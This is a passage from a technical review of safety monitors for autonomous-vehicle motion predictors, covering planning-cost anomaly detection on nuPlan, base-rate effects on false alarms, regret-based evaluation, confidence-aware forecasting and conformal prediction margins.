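false-negative rate ≤ 1 − A(p)

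For M = 59 and p = 0.05, the bounds are as follows:

| Alarm at or above | False-positive rate, at most | False-negative rate, at most |
|---|---|---|
| The highest sample | 4.8% | 95.2% |
| The 58th-ranked sample | 19.9% | 80.1% |
| The 57th-ranked sample | 42.9% | 57.1% |
| The 55th-ranked sample | 82.8% | 17.2% |
| The 53rd-ranked sample | 97.3% | 2.7% |

If the alarm sounds only when the cost exceeds every sample, A(p) is 0.95^59, or 4.8%. Fifty-nine is the smallest number of samples that brings A(p) below 5%. Engineers can calculate the whole table without labelled failures, which Farid and colleagues call data-free calibration.

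The two bounds always sum to 1, so an engineer can make either one small but not both. This is because both describe the same worst case, a cost right on the boundary, where q = p. The detector raises an alarm for such a cost with probability A(p) and raises none with probability 1 − A(p). Raising an alarm is a mistake if the cost lies just outside the top 5%, and not raising one is a mistake if it lies just inside. More samples do not change this, since some cost can always lie on the boundary.

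For costs further from the boundary, the detector does much better than the bounds suggest. The table gives the probability of an alarm with 59 samples:

| Chance the predictor gave of a cost this high | Alarm above every sample | Alarm at or above the 55th | Alarm at or above the 53rd |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 55% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
| 5% | 4.8% | 83% | 97% |
| 10% | 0.2% | 28% | 62% |
| 20% | Under 0.1% | 0.5% | 3.5% |

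With an alarm at the 55th rank, the detector almost never misses a cost in the top 1% and almost never flags one outside the top 20%. Both limits are useful to a carmaker that can accept some uncertainty between them. More samples would narrow the uncertain range.

The bound on false positives limits how often a harmless cost raises an alarm. Farid and colleagues also treat it as a measure of confidence in an alarm, but this does not follow from the theorem, because the share of alarms that are correct depends partly on how common anomalies are. On a drive with no anomalies, every alarm would be false, however low the bound.

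### The nuPlan test

Farid and colleagues tested the detector on 260 scenarios from nuPlan, divided into 2,568 horizons. They hand-labelled 3.5% of the horizons, about 90, as failures. They compared the detector with other monitors, including one that calculated where road users could physically go (reachability) and one that measured how improbable the observed movement was under the forecast (likelihood).

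| Monitor | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Planning cost | 0.946 |
| Reachability | 0.862 |
| Likelihood | 0.693 |

The likelihood monitor's weak result supports the detector's main idea, because a likelihood monitor reacts to any surprising movement, even one that leaves the self-driving car more room.

At its best setting, the detector had a false-positive rate of 8.4% and a false-negative rate of 7.9%. The false-negative rate is uncertain because it is based on about seven misses among 90 failures. If those failures were independent, the true rate could plausibly be from 4% to 15%, but the range should be wider because each scenario supplied about ten horizons. A carmaker would also have to choose the setting before it knew which one worked best.

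Farid and colleagues got a worse result when they relied on the theorem. A detector set for a false-negative rate of 5% missed 13.9% of the failures. The theorem limits how often the detector misses a cost in the top share of the predictor's own distribution. A person labelling a recording, however, judges whether the forecast failed in a way that mattered, and some of those failures may have costs outside that top share. The detector can miss them without contradicting the theorem. The paper does not state how many samples the experiments used, so the 5% setting is hard to reproduce exactly.

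### How many alarms are true

An AUROC of 0.946 sounds close to perfect, but most of the alarms in this test were false. Let π be the share of horizons that are failures. Then

share of alarms that are true = π (1 − FNR) / [π (1 − FNR) + (1 − π) FPR]

where FNR and FPR are the false-negative and false-positive rates. In the nuPlan test, the detector at its best setting caught about 83 of the 90 failures and flagged about 208 of the 2,478 harmless horizons. That makes 291 alarms, of which about 28% were true.

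Failures should be much rarer on the road than in a set of test scenarios. If one horizon in a thousand were a failure, 100,000 horizons would contain 100 failures. The detector would catch 92 of them and raise about 8,400 false alarms, so only about 1% of its alarms would be true. For half of its alarms to be true, its false-positive rate would have to fall from 8.4% to about 0.09%.

A test with many failures can hide this problem. De Vita and colleagues, for example, ran their collision test on 1,000 safe and 1,000 collision episodes. The same two error rates give very different results depending on how common failures are:

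| Share of cases that are failures | Share of alarms that are true |
|---|---|
| 50%, as in a balanced test | 92% |
| 3.5%, as in the nuPlan test | 28% |
| 0.1% | 1% |

The calculation assumes that the error rates stay the same as failures become rarer. They may well fall, because much ordinary driving is easier than a test scenario and should cause fewer false alarms. But they would have to fall about ninetyfold before an alarm was more likely to be true than false.

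### High rank and real harm

The detector's guarantee concerns where a cost ranks within the predictor's own distribution. A high rank often goes with harm, as the nuPlan result shows, but it can occur without harm and harm can occur without it. Here are three invented cases, with an alarm for costs in the top 5%:

| Situation | Predicted costs | Observed cost | Alarm | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
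| A cyclist on a wide, quiet road wobbles slightly | All between 1.0 and 1.1 | 1.2 | Yes | No |
| A van pulls out after a forecast that it would wait | All near 2 | 50 | Yes | Yes |
| A van pulls out after a forecast with a 20% chance of it | 80% near 2, 20% near 50 | 50 | No | Yes |

In the last case, the forecast may have been reasonable. It included a serious risk that the planner did not avoid, so changing the planner might help more than changing the predictor. But a passenger would still expect the safety system to react, and a monitor that detects only surprises would not react to this case.

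The quality of the predictor also affects how often the alarm goes off. If its forecasts are far too wide, almost nothing that happens will be in the top 5%, so the alarm will almost never go off. If they are far too narrow or centred in the wrong place, ordinary driving will set it off constantly, as happened in a simulator test by Nakamura and colleagues, where the detector flagged every scenario.

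Farid and colleagues could have used a fixed cost limit instead of a rank, but a suitable limit is hard to find. *Task-Aware Risk Estimation of Perception Failures for Autonomous Vehicles* (Antonante, Veer and colleagues, 2023), which shares three authors with their paper, explains why. An acceptable distance to the next car in a traffic jam would be dangerous on a motorway, so a single limit would be too strict in one place or too lax in the other. A rank adapts to the scene automatically. Requiring both a high rank and a cost above some minimum could keep that advantage and would prevent the cyclist's wobble from causing an alarm. However, engineers would need data to set the minimum, so the detector would lose part of the appeal of calibration without data.

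### Repeated checks

Even a perfect predictor would set off the alarm now and then. If its probabilities are exactly right, the observed cost falls in the top 5% of the predicted costs 5% of the time, by definition. Over 60 independent checks, the chance of at least one such cost is

1 − 0.95^60 = 95%.

At one check a second, that takes a minute. These costs are p-quantile anomalies, so the resulting alarms are not false positives in the theorem's sense, but a passenger whose car braked for no reason would consider them false alarms.

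The detector's actual alarm rate depends on the chosen rank. With a perfect predictor and 59 samples, the observed cost is equally likely to take any of 60 places among the sampled costs. On average, it is above every sample in one of 60 checks and at or above the 53rd-lowest sample in seven of 60. The chance of at least one alarm in 60 independent checks is therefore 64% if the cost must exceed every sample, and more than 99.9% if it only has to reach the 53rd.

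In practice, the checks are not independent, and neither are the errors in a CUSUM total, so alarms come in clusters. The average number of alarms stays the same, but the quiet periods between clusters are longer, so the chance of at least one alarm in a given minute is lower than calculated.

An engineer could compensate by making p smaller. To keep the chance of any anomaly in 60 checks below 5%, p would have to be about 0.08%. To keep the false-positive bound below 5% as well, the detector would need about 3,600 samples instead of 59 and would have to compute a planning cost for each. It would also flag only the most extreme surprises. Waiting for several alarms in a row takes less computation but leaves the car less time to react.

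### A version that does not wait for the outcome

Like the CUSUM monitors, the detector has to wait to see what other road users do. Antonante and colleagues avoided this wait in a monitor for perception failures, such as a missed car or a wrong speed. Their monitor compares the costs predicted from the scene as the car perceives it with those predicted from a plausible alternative scene that corrects a suspected fault. For example, if a camera misses a car that the radar has found, the alternative scene includes that car.

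Let A be a random cost from the perceived scene and B one from the alternative. The monitor sets θ to the cost that a large share of the perceived scene's futures, such as 95%, do not exceed. It then estimates

R = Pr(B > θ | A ≤ θ),

which is the chance that the alternative scene is costly when the perceived one is not. In the experiments, the monitor raised an alarm when it was 90% confident that R was above 0.9. A missed car on a side street barely changes the costs, so R stays low. A missed car in the ego vehicle's path pushes most of the costs above θ.

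Antonante and colleagues tested this on 100 nuPlan scenarios that they designed by hand, each with at least one perception fault. They ran the scenarios in closed loop and counted one as high-risk if it ended in a collision, a more objective standard than a hand label. The best version had twice the F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) of the best alternative method. Its first alarm came an average of 4.72 seconds before the collision, or about 65 metres of travel at 50 km/h.

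However, the test made the task easier than it would be on the road. The researchers created each alternative scene by adding small errors to the true one, with a standard deviation of 0.2 metres for positions, so the monitor received a nearly correct scene. In a real car, another program would have to detect the fault and work out what the scene probably looks like.

The guarantee also does not seem to cover the version with the best results, which used p = 0.99. With 1,000 samples and 90% confidence, the proof allows for an error of √(ln 20 / 2000), or 0.039, in each estimated share. The formula therefore raises θ until a share p + 0.039 of the samples have costs at or below it. At p = 0.99, that share is more than 100%, so no θ is high enough and the published formula would never raise an alarm. The software presumably handles this case in a way the proof does not describe.

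This approach does not directly apply to wrong forecasts. If two sensors disagree, the car can build an alternative scene from the more reliable sensor's data. Sensors cannot measure the future, so alternative forecasts would have to come from another source, such as a second predictor.

### Guarantees about harm

Engineers can also set the threshold from past failures, so that the guarantee covers what people have labelled as harmful. *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction* (Luo et al., 2021) does this for a system that alerts drivers. Conformal prediction turns past scores into a guarantee about the next one. Suppose a monitor has scored 19 past failures, and the alarm threshold is the lowest of those scores. If the next failure is of the same general kind, its score is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the ranking, so it falls below all the others and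 escapes the alarm at most one time in 20.

That gives a false-negative rate of at most 5% for labelled failures. Farid and colleagues aimed for the same rate, but their detector missed 13.9%. The guarantee holds even if the score is poor. In Luo and colleagues' experiments, worse scores led to more false alarms but not more missed failures. However, somebody has to collect and label the failures, and the next failure has to resemble them, which a new kind of failure, like the pickup towed at an angle, might not.

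Repeated checks need a different method because a guarantee for one check does not extend to a whole drive. *Barrier Function Conformal Safety Clearance Certification with CVaR for Driving Trajectory Selection* (2026) applies conformal prediction to complete drives, and to safety clearance (the margin the car actually keeps) rather than the rank of a cost. For each past drive, the method records only the worst error at any planning step. With 99 past drives, for example, engineers could use the 95th-smallest of these worst errors as a safety allowance. The worst error on a new drive would then have at least a 95% probability of staying within that allowance.

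This works even if the checks within a drive depend strongly on each other, because each drive contributes a single number. It assumes that the new drive is comparable to the past ones, so a car calibrated in dry weather has no guarantee in snow. The allowance may also be large, because the worst moment of a drive determines that drive's number. A planner that kept such a large allowance everywhere could become very cautious.

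### Simpler warning signs

Other recent monitors are trained on examples to recognize plans that go wrong. *Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) presents RiskMonitor, which is for systems that predict and plan in one network. Its tests measure how well it detects plans that lead to a collision. A collision is closer to harm than a high rank is, but the monitor requires training data.

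A learned monitor may not need much information. Advani, Hogale and Kumar (2026), in *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving*, cite Farid and colleagues as a reason to test monitors on errors that affect planning. They studied VAD, another system that predicts and plans in one network, and trained monitors to detect plans that deviated from the recorded car's path by more than 2 metres on average. A monitor that used VAD's internal planning features had an AUROC of 0.868. One that used only 24 numbers describing the ego vehicle's state, driving command and planned path reached 0.924.

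Advani and colleagues acknowledge that part of that success may be circular, because the planned path is also used to calculate the error. A fast car also covers more ground, so the same mistake in speed or heading puts it further from the recorded path. They therefore repeated the test with other kinds of failure, including touching the road boundary and coming too close to other road users. Adding the internal features to the 24 numbers again brought no clear improvement. A complicated monitor may thus be partly detecting difficult situations, such as driving fast through a bend. Researchers who propose a new cost-based detector should compare it with a monitor that uses only the car's speed and plan.

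## Measuring afterwards whether a wrong forecast mattered

After a drive, engineers can estimate how much a wrong forecast worsened the ego vehicle's driving. Many researchers instead use displacement error to decide which forecasts failed, because they can compute it from any recorded drive. In several experiments, however, a predictor's accuracy on recorded data was a poor indicator of how well a car drove with it.

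### Accurate predictors and good driving

In *What Truly Matters in Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving?*, Tran, Wu and colleagues (2023) compared eight predictors in SUMMIT, a simulator of crowded city traffic in which other road users react to the self-driving car. The predictors ranged in complexity from one that assumed every road user would keep a constant velocity to neural networks such as HiVT. They tested each predictor in 50 scenarios with each of two planners: RVO, which considers a single future, and DESPOT, which allows for uncertainty. The driving score was the average of separate scores for safety, speed and smoothness.

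The researchers measured each predictor's ADE on a fixed set of recordings from the simulator, then again while the predictor was driving. Smaller errors should mean better driving, so a perfect guide would have a correlation of −1. Their published figures imply roughly these correlations:

| Planner | ADE on recordings | ADE while driving |
|---|---|---|
| RVO | 0 | −0.77 |
| DESPOT | +0.65 | −0.51 |

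On recordings, less accurate predictors even seemed to go with better driving by DESPOT, although with eight predictors that could be chance.

Tran and colleagues mainly blame what they call the dynamics gap. In a recording, the ego vehicle's path is fixed, so the predictor has no influence on what happens next. On the road, a forecast changes how the ego vehicle moves, other drivers respond, and the predictor must then forecast their response. The dynamics gap accounted for 77.0% of the mismatch with RVO and 70.3% with DESPOT. Scoring several paths instead of one removed 70% of the RVO mismatch by itself, so these percentages can't be added together as shares of a whole. Counting only errors about road users who might affect the ego vehicle's plan removed 17% with RVO and 12% with DESPOT.

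Computing time also affected DESPOT's scores. When the simulator ran in real time, DESPOT scored 0.753 with the constant-velocity model, which took 1 millisecond per forecast, and 0.616 with HiVT, which took 24 milliseconds. When the simulator ran at a thirtieth of that speed, the scores were almost equal, at 0.761 and 0.753 respectively.

A newer test gave similar results with real road layouts and traffic. Bouzidi, Schlauch and colleagues (2025), in *Closing the Loop*, chose 50 nuPlan scenes in which the ego vehicle and another road user nearly reached the same point at the same time. They used one planner that follows only the most likely forecast and a contingency planner that prepares for several. The table includes an "oracle" that knew exactly what the others would do, and a kinematic predictor that ignores the road layout:

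| Predictor | minADE on test data | Driving score, single-forecast planner | Driving score, contingency planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | 0 m | 0.746 | 0.881 |
| Wayformer | 0.50 m | 0.654 | 0.837 |
| MTR | 0.60 m | 0.697 | 0.818 |
| MTR-Mini | 0.64 m | 0.697 | 0.850 |
| Kinematic | 2.23 m or more | 0.697 | 0.748 |

MTR-Mini has 86% fewer parameters than MTR and is slightly less accurate, but the car drove at least as well with it under either planner. With the contingency planner, the collision rate was 2% for MTR-Mini and 8% for MTR, a difference of only three collisions in 50 scenes. Driving with that planner did get clearly worse once the average error in simulation passed about 1.3 metres. Changing the planner had a larger effect than most changes of predictor. The contingency planner with crude kinematic forecasts scored about the same as the other planner with perfect forecasts.

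Da and colleagues compared results across scenes instead of across predictors. They ran three predictors with one planner in 9,059 nuScenes scenarios and reversed the sign of ADE, so that a higher score meant a better forecast. The correlation between this score and driving performance was between −0.34 and −0.40, so the car tended to drive better in scenes with larger errors. The errors are unlikely to have caused the better driving, since a fast, open road can produce both. Cars cover more ground there, which increases errors in metres, and the ego vehicle makes good progress. The score's correlation with collisions was close to zero.

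Their own measure combines accuracy with the spread of the predicted paths, and gives the spread more weight when a neural network rates the scene as critical. Its correlation with driving performance was between 0.18 and 0.27. This is at least in the right direction, but even the higher figure explains only about 7% of the variation in driving performance.

A change in a forecast can also alter the car's decisions without altering the forecast's displacement error. Wang (2026), in *From Learned-Mode AV-Traffic Pairing to Planner Decisions*, used a predictor that outputs six possible futures, each with a path for the ego vehicle and matching paths for everyone else. In one future, the ego vehicle might go while the cross traffic gives way. Wang broke up these pairs but kept every path and its probability, so the displacement scores stayed the same. In tests on 1,400 Argoverse 2 scenes, the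 planner's choice changed on 3.0% of the routes considered, or 8.1% with a setting that made it rely more on the pairing. The effect on regret was too small to tell whether the new choices were better or worse.

*Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) examined scores, computed from recordings, for the car's own planned path. A combined score that includes progress and collisions had a rank correlation of 0.90 with closed-loop driving, although only eight methods had results for both. This suggests that scores based on recordings can be useful if they measure something closer to driving.

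### Weighting errors by their effect on the plan

Ivanovic and Pavone (2021), in *Injecting Planning-Awareness into Prediction and Detection Evaluation*, keep displacement error but give more weight to the road users who affect the ego vehicle's plan. For n road users,

planning-informed error = (1/n) Σ f(g_a) × error_a, where g_a = |∂c / ∂ŝ_a|

Here c is the planning cost and ŝ_a is the forecast for road user a. The sensitivity g_a measures how much the cost would change if that forecast moved slightly. One choice for the weight is f = 1 + g_a / Σg. Suppose the forecasts for two cars are both wrong by 2 metres, and the sensitivities are 0.9 and 0.1. The weights are then 1.9 and 1.1, and the planning-informed error is (3.8 + 2.2) / 2 = 3 metres.

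Ivanovic and Pavone learn the cost function from human driving so that the result does not depend on one company's planner. They choose six features, such as distance from the lane centre and closeness to other road users, and find the weights that make the recorded human paths look like good solutions. On nuScenes, the road users closest to the ego vehicle usually had little effect on its plan, because many were pedestrians on the pavement. Distance alone is therefore a poor measure of importance. The most likely paths from the predictor Trajectron++ were most accurate for the vehicles that affected the plan most.

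In a simulated head-on encounter, Ivanovic and Pavone compared two wrong forecasts with the same ADE. One veered into the ego vehicle's path and had a sensitivity of 0.90. The other veered away and had a sensitivity of 0.21. The sensitivity for the other vehicle's actual path was 0.57. They used the weight

f = 1 + max(0, g_forecast − g_actual),

which is 1.33 for the first forecast and 1 for the second. The paper reports a 25% higher error for the first, but these weights make it a third higher.

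A more serious problem is that this weight penalises a forecast for making a road user seem more important than it was, but not for making it seem less important. A forecast that wrongly shows an oncoming car veering away gets no extra weight, although it hides a danger. In the earlier example of two cars side by side, the wrong forecast would probably get extra weight if the other car moved away and none if it moved closer. The weight based on g_a / Σg would be the same in both cases, because it depends only on the forecast. It also never exceeds 2, so a 10-metre error about a distant car still counts for more than a 2-metre error about one in the ego vehicle's path.

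### Two versions of regret

Regret avoids these problems because it compares what the ego vehicle did with what it could have done. Nakamura and colleagues start with the standard version:

reward regret = max R(a, h) − R(a′, h)

Here h is what the other road users did, a′ is the plan the ego vehicle carried out, and the maximum is over all the plans a it could have chosen. R is the planner's reward, which is like planning cost with the sign reversed. If the best available plan would have had a reward of 10 and the plan carried out had a reward of 2, the regret is 8. A wrong forecast about a distant car adds no regret if the ego vehicle would have driven the same way anyway.

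But a difference of 8 may be serious in one scene and minor in another. In one of Nakamura and colleagues' simulated scenes, the ego vehicle expected a stopped truck to move off, changed lanes and collided, with a reward regret of 11.4. In another, it swerved sharply to avoid nearby traffic, with a reward regret of 11.7. The collision therefore ranked slightly below the swerve.

The second version converts rewards into probabilities first:

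P(a) = e^R(a, h) / Σ e^R(b, h)

probability regret = max P(a) − P(a′)

The sum covers all candidate plans b, so the regret always lies between 0 and 1. With this version, the collision scored 0.56 and the swerve 0.34, which is the order most people would expect.

The reason for the new order is less convincing. When rewards differ by more than 11, the executed plan has less than e^−11, or about 0.00002, of the best plan's probability, unless the rewards are rescaled first. The regret is then almost exactly the probability of the best plan. Here are two invented scenes:

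| Rewards of the other plans | Reward of the executed plan | Reward regret | Probability regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and −3 | −11 | 11 | 0.95 |
| 0, 0 and 0 | −11 | 11 | 0.33 |

The car did equally badly in both scenes, but in the second, three equally good alternatives shared the probability. A car that crashed despite having many easy ways to avoid it could therefore score lower than a car that crashed with only one. The score also depends on how many similar plans the software generates.

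The choice made little difference in this study, since 95% of the scenes the two versions picked were the same. The stronger reason for using probabilities is that some planners have no reward function. These planners learn from examples which paths are likely, and engineers can estimate the probabilities by sampling paths from them. Nakamura and colleagues did this with 250 samples for their small wheeled robot. The regret was 0.307 when the robot collided with the pedestrian, compared with 0.053 when its forecast was wrong but harmless and 0.078 when its forecast was right.

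### The study of 96 scenarios

The main driving test used 96 simulated scenarios of 20 seconds each, with starting positions from nuScenes. The predictor, Agentformer, was trained on real nuScenes traffic, while BITS, a learned simulation of human driving, controlled the other cars. Nakamura and colleagues ranked the scenarios by displacement error and by regret and took the top 20 from each list.

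Only about seven of the 20 scenes (35%) appeared in both selections. Two random selections of 20 from 96 would share about four, so displacement error was only a little better than chance at finding the scenes with high regret. In one scene with high displacement error but not high regret, the predictor kept forecasting that a faraway vehicle would change lanes.

The researchers also tried the planning-cost detector of Farid and colleagues, which raises an alarm when the actual cost is near the top of the range the forecasts implied. It flagged all 96 scenarios. Nakamura and colleagues suspect that the simulated drivers behaved too differently from those in nuScenes, so the predicted rewards no longer matched the real ones. Agentformer's average displacement error rose from 0.37 metres on nuScenes to more than 0.6 metres in the simulator, which supports this explanation.

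Repeated checks may also have contributed, since they occasionally set off this detector even with a perfect predictor. The comparison also favoured regret, because a ranking always selects 20 scenes, while the detector had to judge each scene yes or no. Still, an alarm that goes off in every scene gives the planner no information, and the same could happen to a car in an unfamiliar city. Regret is less affected by such a shift because it doesn't use the predicted costs as its standard.

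### Retraining on high-regret scenes

Engineers can use regret to choose training data. Nakamura and colleagues set aside 20 of the 96 scenarios for testing and retrained part of Agentformer on different selections from the other 76. They repeated each retraining three times. These are the average results in the high-regret test scenes:

| Scenes used for retraining | Collision cost | Change | Probability regret |
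|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.8 | | 0.034 |
| 20 with the lowest regret | 7.5 | −31% | 0.019 |
| 20 at random | 7.2 | −33% | 0.016 |
| 20 with the highest regret | 3.8 | −65% | 0.016 |
| All 76 | 1.2 | −89% | 0.013 |

The 65% reduction is large, but the test set contained only three high-regret scenes. Training on random scenes also produced about half of that reduction, probably because any data from the simulator helped the predictor adapt to the simulator's drivers. Regret itself fell just as much with random scenes as with high-regret ones. Training on all 76 scenes worked best, so a carmaker has reason to select scenes only when it has too much data to train on everything.

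The researchers also had to change the training method. Agentformer's original training penalises it for forecasting that another car will hit the ego vehicle, but many high-regret scenes contained such collisions. In a single trial with the original penalties, retraining increased the collision cost by 34%. When the researchers removed only the collision penalty, retraining reduced the cost by 31%.

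More accurate forecasts were associated with better driving only in the high-regret scenes. This may partly explain why average accuracy is a poor guide to driving quality, since in most scenes of a large dataset, small improvements in the forecast do not change the plan.

### What the regret calculation assumes

Engineers can compute regret only after the other road users have moved, so it is not itself a run-time alarm. The calculation also changes the ego vehicle's plan but keeps everyone else's actions the same, although they might have reacted. Suppose the ego vehicle pulls out in front of a van, and the van brakes hard to avoid a crash. In the calculation, the van brakes whatever the ego vehicle does, so pulling out can look like a good decision. If the ego vehicle instead waits for a van that would have let it in, the recorded van drives straight through the gap. Going first then looks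 like it would have caused a collision, so the regret for waiting is too low.

A carmaker could rerun each alternative plan in a simulator with reactive traffic, such as *nuPlan-R* (2025). The result would depend on how realistic the simulated drivers are, but the large dynamics gap that Tran and colleagues found suggests that ignoring reactions altogether is a serious omission.

Nakamura and colleagues also assume that the planner makes the best decision its reward function allows. Real planners often don't. In Bouzidi and colleagues' tests, the single-forecast planner had collisions in 12% of scenes and the contingency planner in 2%, even with perfect forecasts. Regret would blame such failures on the predictor. Engineers could separate the two causes by running the planner again with the true futures:

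total regret = (R_best − R_informed) + (R_informed − R_actual)

R_informed is the reward of the plan the planner chooses when it is given the other road users' actual future movements. If the three rewards are 10, 7 and 2, the total regret is 8, of which 3 comes from the planner and 5 from the forecast. Bouzidi and colleagues similarly compared each predictor's driving score with the oracle's. A badly designed reward function would still distort both parts.

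Finally, the logs must be accurate. If the car never detected a pedestrian, a near miss with that pedestrian adds nothing to the regret. Gaps are common even in well-known datasets. In Wang's study, the recordings contained on average 72.6% of other road users' future positions, and only 15 of the 1,400 scenes were complete. Wang therefore treated the regret results as secondary evidence.

### Regret as a label for monitors

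Despite these problems, regret could provide better labels for monitors than displacement error does. Farid and colleagues had to label failures by hand, while software can compute regret for every plan in a log. The choice of label could also change how accurate a monitor appears. A monitor that flagged exactly the 20 scenes with the largest displacement errors would make no mistakes when graded by displacement error. But only seven of those scenes are also among the 20 failures identified by regret, so when graded by regret the monitor would miss 13 of the 20 failures (a false-negative rate of 65%) and flag 13 of the 76 other scenes (a false-positive rate of 17%).

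Engineers could train a monitor on regret by adapting the modules that learn to predict displacement error. After a drive, they would compute the regret for each forecast and train the monitor to estimate it from the data the car had at the time, including the tracks, the forecast and the plan. The monitor could then estimate regret on the road before the outcome is known.

Nakamura and colleagues suggest using regret data for run-time monitors as future work, and there seems to be no published driving monitor trained this way. A related approach exists for robots that handle objects. *ReAP* (2026) trains one model to recognise a failure from what the robot sees, and another to estimate the risk of its next planned actions. Both learn from whether past attempts succeeded. Every moment of a successful attempt gets a risk label of 0. In a failed attempt of T steps, the label at step t is

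y = t / (T − 1),

so it rises steadily from 0 at the start to 1 at the end. Nobody has to mark when the attempt went wrong, but the labels also don't identify the decision that caused the failure. Regret could do that for a car, because engineers can compute it separately each time the car replans.

A monitor trained on regret labels would need far more than 20 high-regret scenes, which are rare in ordinary driving. The labels would also apply to only one planner, so a carmaker that changed its planner would have to recompute them and retrain the monitor.

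## Widening forecasts when they have been wrong

The monitors described so far give a yes-or-no answer, and in ordinary driving most of their alarms would probably be false. False alarms matter less if the response is mild, so researchers have designed planners that keep more space around other road users when recent forecasts have been worse. Bayesian model confidence does this by estimating how far to trust the predictor from how well it explains people's latest movements. Conformal prediction measures past forecast errors and keeps a margin that would have covered most of them.

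### A model of a person with adjustable confidence

Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018), in *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions*, forecast where a walking person would go so that a small drone could fly around them. Their model is "noisily rational", which means that people usually choose actions that serve their goals, but not always. The probability of action u in situation x is

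P(u | x, β) = e^(β Q(x, u)) / Σ e^(β Q(x, v))

where the sum covers all possible actions v. Q measures how well an action serves the goal. For someone walking to a known place, it is minus the length of the shortest route that begins with that action. If β is zero, all actions are equally likely. If β is very large, the person almost always takes the best one.

Cognitive scientists use β to describe how rational a person is. Fisac and colleagues use it to describe how well the model fits. Someone who walks around spilled coffee is behaving sensibly, but looks irrational to a model that has no information about the spill. After each observed action, the software updates its belief in each value of β:

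new belief in β = P(observed action | x, β) × old belief in β / (sum of the same product over all values of β)

Suppose there are only two values. The confident model gives "straight" a probability of 0.95, the unconfident one gives it 0.5, and both start with equal belief. The person then turns twice. The confident model gave each turn a probability of 0.05, so its new probability is

0.05² / (0.05² + 0.5²) = 0.01.

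The forecast averages the two models according to these beliefs:

| Observed so far | Probability of the confident model | Forecast for "straight" |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.50 | 0.725 |
| One turn | 0.09 | 0.541 |
| Two turns | 0.01 | 0.504 |

Confidence returns more slowly than it falls. Each step straight ahead multiplies the odds of the confident model by only 0.95 / 0.5 = 1.9, so it takes eight such steps for that model to become the more likely one again. Fisac and colleagues shorten this recovery by moving the beliefs slightly back towards equality at every step, which gives older observations less weight. If the beliefs moved a tenth of the way back to their starting values each time, four steps would be enough.

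The method widens the forecast but doesn't correct it. In this example, the predicted probability of another turn never rises above one half, however often the person turns. To forecast the new direction, the software would also have to revise its estimate of the person's goal. Fisac and colleagues do this by updating beliefs about several known goals along with β.

### Tests with a drone and walking people

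Fisac and colleagues recorded 48 walks by 16 people and replayed them while a simulated drone flew to its own goal. They compared the adjustable model, which used about ten values of β, with a model fixed at high confidence (β = 10) and one fixed at low confidence (β = 0.05). When people walked straight to a known goal, all three did about equally well. When people walked around a spill that was missing from the model, the drone stayed further away from them and reached its goal sooner with the adjustable model. When people walked to an unknown goal, the drone arrived several seconds sooner with the adjustable model than with either fixed one, and kept a similar distance from people.

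The people in the recordings could not react to the drone, and the model assumes that people don't react to it. The tests took place in a small room with one person at a time. Fisac and colleagues also flew a real drone around a person as a demonstration, but they reported no measurements from it.

The low-confidence drone flew closer to people in the spill test, which is surprising because its forecasts were the widest. This may be because the planner rejects a position only if its collision probability exceeds 1%, and a wider forecast spreads the same probability more thinly. The collision zone around the drone is a square with sides of 0.3 metres, or 0.09 square metres, before any allowance for the drone straying from its plan. If the person were equally likely to be anywhere in an area larger than 9 square metres, the chance of a collision at any one point would be below 1%, so the drone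 could fly straight through the middle of the forecast.

The planner also treats the risk at a path's riskiest moment as the risk of the whole path. If ten moments each had an independent risk of 0.9%, the path would pass the 1% test with a total risk of 8.6%. The true risk should be lower than this because the risks at neighbouring moments overlap and the drone replans constantly, but 1% is still a target for the planner and not a proven limit.

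### From walkers to cars

Fridovich-Keil, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Confidence-aware motion prediction for real-time collision avoidance*, developed this approach further, still with predictive models of people's motion. Nakamura and Bansal (2022), in *Online Update of Safety Assurances Using Confidence-Based Predictions*, applied it to cars with the predictor Trajectron++, which forecasts steering and acceleration as a Gaussian distribution with mean μ and covariance Σ. They widen that distribution when confidence is low:

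future action ~ N(μ, Σ / β), with β between a chosen minimum and 1

At β = 1, the forecast is unchanged. Suppose the minimum β is 0.1, the car starts with equal belief in 0.1 and 1, and the other driver's steering is three standard deviations from the forecast. That steering is about 18 times as likely under the wide distribution (β = 0.1) as under the narrow one (β = 1). Belief in the wide distribution rises to 95%, β falls to about 0.15, and the standard deviation of the next forecast becomes 2.6 times as large.

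Nakamura and Bansal then cut off the unlikely ends of the distribution and compute every position the other car could reach with the remaining actions. The planner treats all of these positions as occupied, so, unlike in the drone planner, a wider forecast always takes up more space. In one simulated case, another driver made an unexpected U-turn in front of the self-driving car, and the cars crashed when the software ran without adjustable confidence. With adjustable confidence, the software detected the possible collision two seconds earlier, and the car stopped before the stop line.

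Computing the reachable positions takes too long to repeat whenever β changes, so Nakamura and Bansal trained a neural network in advance to give these positions for any range of actions. The safety of the plan therefore also depends on the network's accuracy. Later, *Reachability-Based Confidence-Aware Probabilistic Collision Detection in Highway Driving* (2023) tested a related method on recorded motorway traffic and simulated cut-ins. *Fast Confidence-Aware Human Prediction via Hardware-accelerated Bayesian Inference for Safe Robot Navigation* (2026) uses hardware acceleration to speed up the Bayesian calculation.

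### A radius from past errors

Conformal prediction uses only the distances between past forecasts and what happened, so it doesn't need a predictor that gives probabilities for actions, as Bayesian confidence does. Suppose engineers have measured the error of one three-second forecast from each of 99 past drives. If the next drive is of the same kind, its error has a 95% chance of being no larger than the 95th smallest past error. A circle of that radius around the forecast position therefore has at least a 95% chance of containing the road user. The proof is the same ranking argument as for an alarm threshold set from past failures.

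For k past errors and a permitted failure rate δ, the rule is

radius C = the p-th smallest error, where p = (k + 1)(1 − δ), rounded up.

The proof holds for any distribution of errors and even for a poor predictor, though a poor predictor makes the circle large. It does require the errors to be exchangeable, meaning that shuffling the 99 old errors and the new one would not change their joint probability. Errors from successive forecasts in one drive usually aren't exchangeable with errors from other drives because they resemble each other more closely, so ten drives with 1,000 forecasts each should not be counted as 10,000 cases.

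The 95% is also an average over all the sets of 99 drives that engineers might have collected. The true coverage varies from set to set with a standard deviation of about 2 percentage points, so a carmaker could easily end up with 92%. Calibrating on more drives reduces this variation.

### The cost of covering a whole horizon
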